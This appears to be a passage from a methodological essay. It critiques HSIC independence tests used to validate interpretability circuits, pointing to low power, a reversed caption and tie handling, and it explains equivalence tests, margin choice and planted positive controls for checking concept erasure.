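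The size of HSIC doesn't show which circuits pass the test. The induction and indirect object circuits both had an HSIC of 0.001, but their p-values were 0.669 and 0.01. About two-thirds of the shuffled values exceeded the observed one for the induction circuit, so 0.001 was an ordinary value there, while only about 1% did for the indirect object circuit. HSIC values that round to 0.000 also had p-values of both 0.000 and 1.000.

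Of the four circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit passed, and its dataset has just 40 sequences of 300 tokens. If each sequence provides one pair of scores, a linear test would miss a correlation of 0.3 more than half the time and would reach 80% power only for a correlation of about 0.44. Shi and colleagues describe their tests as stringent and treat a pass as strong evidence for a circuit, but they did not study how often the tests miss dependence. With 40 sequences, the test could easily miss a substantial dependence.

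A rejection is also hard to interpret. As with the two X-ray networks, the shared input can make the scores dependent even if the remaining model cannot perform the task. In the induction task, for example, the score is the log probability of the correct next token, and both the full model and what remains of it may assign higher probability to common tokens than to rare ones.

### A reversed caption and tied values

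The paper's main table marks each result with a tick or a cross. According to its caption, a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis. But in the independence row, the induction circuit has a tick and a p-value of 0.669, while the indirect object circuit has a cross and a p-value of 0.01. In the appendix, retaining the null hypothesis counts as passing the independence test, so a tick must mean a pass. A reader who relied on the caption would draw the opposite conclusion about every circuit in that row.

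The p-values of 1.000 also conflict with the printed algorithm, which computes the p-value as the fraction of shuffles whose HSIC is strictly greater than the observed value. Researchers made each of the two compiled circuits by translating a known program directly into a network's weights, so the full model should solve its task exactly. Its score, the distance between its output and the correct one, should then be zero for every input. A constant score gives an HSIC of zero before and after every shuffle, so no shuffle exceeds the observed value and the algorithm should return a p-value of 0.

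If every shuffled value ties with the observed value, the printed algorithm would count no shuffles and give a p-value of 0, which rejects independence. Counting ties, as the definition in *Quantization-based LHS for dependent inputs* does, gives a p-value of 1. Shi and colleagues report 1.000, so their program probably treated ties differently from the printed algorithm.

Counting ties is correct, since a constant is independent of everything. But if the full model's score is constant, the test would give the same result whichever circuit the researchers removed, even one unrelated to the task. The two passes would then not support the test, although the paper presents the compiled circuits as validating its criteria.

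The paper's separate "equivalence test" is also easier to pass with a small sample. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit alone outperforms the full model with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a circuit passes unless the test rejects this. If a circuit does worse than the full model on all five inputs in a sample, the p-value is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 0.088, so the circuit passes. None of the four circuits from trained models passed on the actual data.

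Shi and colleagues also ran tests that a circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected. In one, they compared the effect of removing the proposed circuit with that of removing random circuits of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the proposed circuit changed the model's performance significantly more than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model, this was true of all but the docstring circuit. Low power makes such a test harder to pass, so too little data is less likely to produce a favourable result.

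### Later work on circuit claims

Later papers cite these tests mainly as part of a wider effort to check claims about circuits. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates that remain valid even if a researcher repeatedly checks the results and changes the hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, researchers have no agreed way to assess whether a proposed explanation is complete or minimal.

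Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, cite the work by Shi and colleagues among studies showing that validation choices can change the reported result. Sheng and Fu's own experiments give another example of how the treatment of ties matters. They compared the most important attention heads in versions of a model trained to take steps in mathematical proofs. The versions seemed to share many heads when a fixed rule broke ties between head scores, but far fewer when ties were broken at random.

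### Reversing the null hypothesis

To show that a dependence is absent or negligible, researchers first have to decide how large a dependence would matter. They can then run an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the dependence is at least this large. Rejecting it supports the claim that any dependence is smaller, and the significance level limits how often researchers make that claim wrongly. With this test, low power makes the claim harder to establish, and a larger sample makes it easier, even if a small dependence exists.

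*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) develops such tests for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two groups. Liu and Gandy name HSIC as a possible extension and cite an earlier equivalence test of independence by Chen and colleagues (2023). Since HSIC for a yes-or-no property is a multiple of the squared MMD, their method can already test, for example, whether erased codes still differ between two dialects.

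The more reliable of their two tests amounts to an upper confidence bound. The true MMD between two groups can't exceed the observed MMD plus the sampling errors in the two groups' mean embeddings. This follows from the triangle inequality, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the observed MMD between the two groups.
2. Resample each group many times with replacement, and measure how far its mean embedding moves each time.
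3. Add the two movements for each round of resampling, and take the 95% quantile of these sums.
4. Add this quantile to the observed MMD. The result is an approximate 95% upper bound on the true MMD.
5. Claim that the difference is negligible only if the bound is below the margin chosen in advance.

The other test uses a normal approximation. It has higher power but can find equivalence too often when the margin is small, because the estimate of MMD is no longer approximately normal when the true value is close to zero. The problem also appeared when images of handwritten ones were compared with a mixture of ones and threes. The resampling test's error rate stayed under control in these experiments.

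The bound is conservative, which makes it very loose in a wide layer. Suppose that a layer has 512 independent units with variance 1 and that half the pictures show the object in their upper half. Even if the layer is independent of this property, a Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth gives roughly the following bounds. The last column shows the equivalent difference between the two groups' average activations in a single unit.

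| Pictures | Upper bound on MMD | Largest difference not ruled out, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.138 | 5.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.044 | 1.8 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 | 0.57 |

With 500 pictures, the bound cannot rule out that a unit separates the two halves almost perfectly. An ordinary test with linear kernels needs about 950 pictures to detect a difference of 0.63 standard deviations with 80% power, but ruling out the same difference with this bound takes about 40,000.

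### Choosing what would matter

The margin should depend on how the representation will be used. A researcher erasing dialect from a representation might decide that nobody should be able to identify the dialect from it with more than 52% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.04 between the prediction and the label. Even with a classifier already trained, detecting that correlation with 80% power takes about 4,900 new texts. With 1,000 texts, the power is about 24%.

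Liu and Gandy also propose choosing the margin from the data. They use the smallest margin at which the test reaches a chosen power when the two distributions are equal or differ by at most a given amount. This is useful when no natural margin exists, but smaller samples give larger margins, so a researcher with few pictures could call a large difference negligible. The margin shows how large a difference the sample can rule out, and the researcher still has to decide whether that is small enough.

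A bound on HSIC or MMD also applies only to the kernel that produced it. The coordinate multiplied by 0.05 could have an HSIC below almost any practical margin and still reveal the dialect. An upper bound on HSIC doesn't limit mutual information either, because a representation could store the label in a distant decimal place that hardly affects any distance. A claim that the property is absent can therefore cover only the patterns the chosen kernel responds to, or the accuracy of particular kinds of classifier.

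### Planting a dependence as a positive control

A positive control is a case where the researcher knows that a dependence exists. If the test misses it, a failure to reject independence on the real data means little. The original BERT representations were one such control, and the test rejected independence for them every time. But their dependence on dialect was much stronger than what remained after erasure, so this result does not show that the test could detect a weak dependence in 1,000 texts.

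A more informative control plants the smallest dependence that would matter, as described earlier for planning a sample. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses a similar construction to study how well its erasure method works when the concept is related to other information. It adds noise to one hidden variable and splits the resulting scores into four equal groups, which serve as the concept label. The dependence can range from none to complete while the groups stay equal in size. The same approach could measure a test's power on erased codes, with scores taken from one direction of the code and split into two groups in the original proportions.

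If the test rejects in 95% of samples with the planted dependence, it would miss a real dependence of the same kind and strength only 5% of the time. For that kind of dependence, a failure to reject then has the same error rate as an equivalence test at level 0.05. In the layer with 512 units, a linear HSIC test reaches 95% power to detect a correlation of 0.3 in one unit with about 1,300 pictures. The general bound requires far more, 40,000, to rule out a similar difference between two groups. However, the planted control covers only the patterns that the researcher planted. Repeating it with other directions and with non-linear patterns broadens the claim.

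A researcher could leave the induction circuit in place and remove a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The remaining model should still perform much of the task, so its score should depend on the full model's score. If the HSIC test on the same 40 sequences failed to reject independence again, the original p-value of 0.669 would not be evidence that removing the induction circuit had removed the model's ability.
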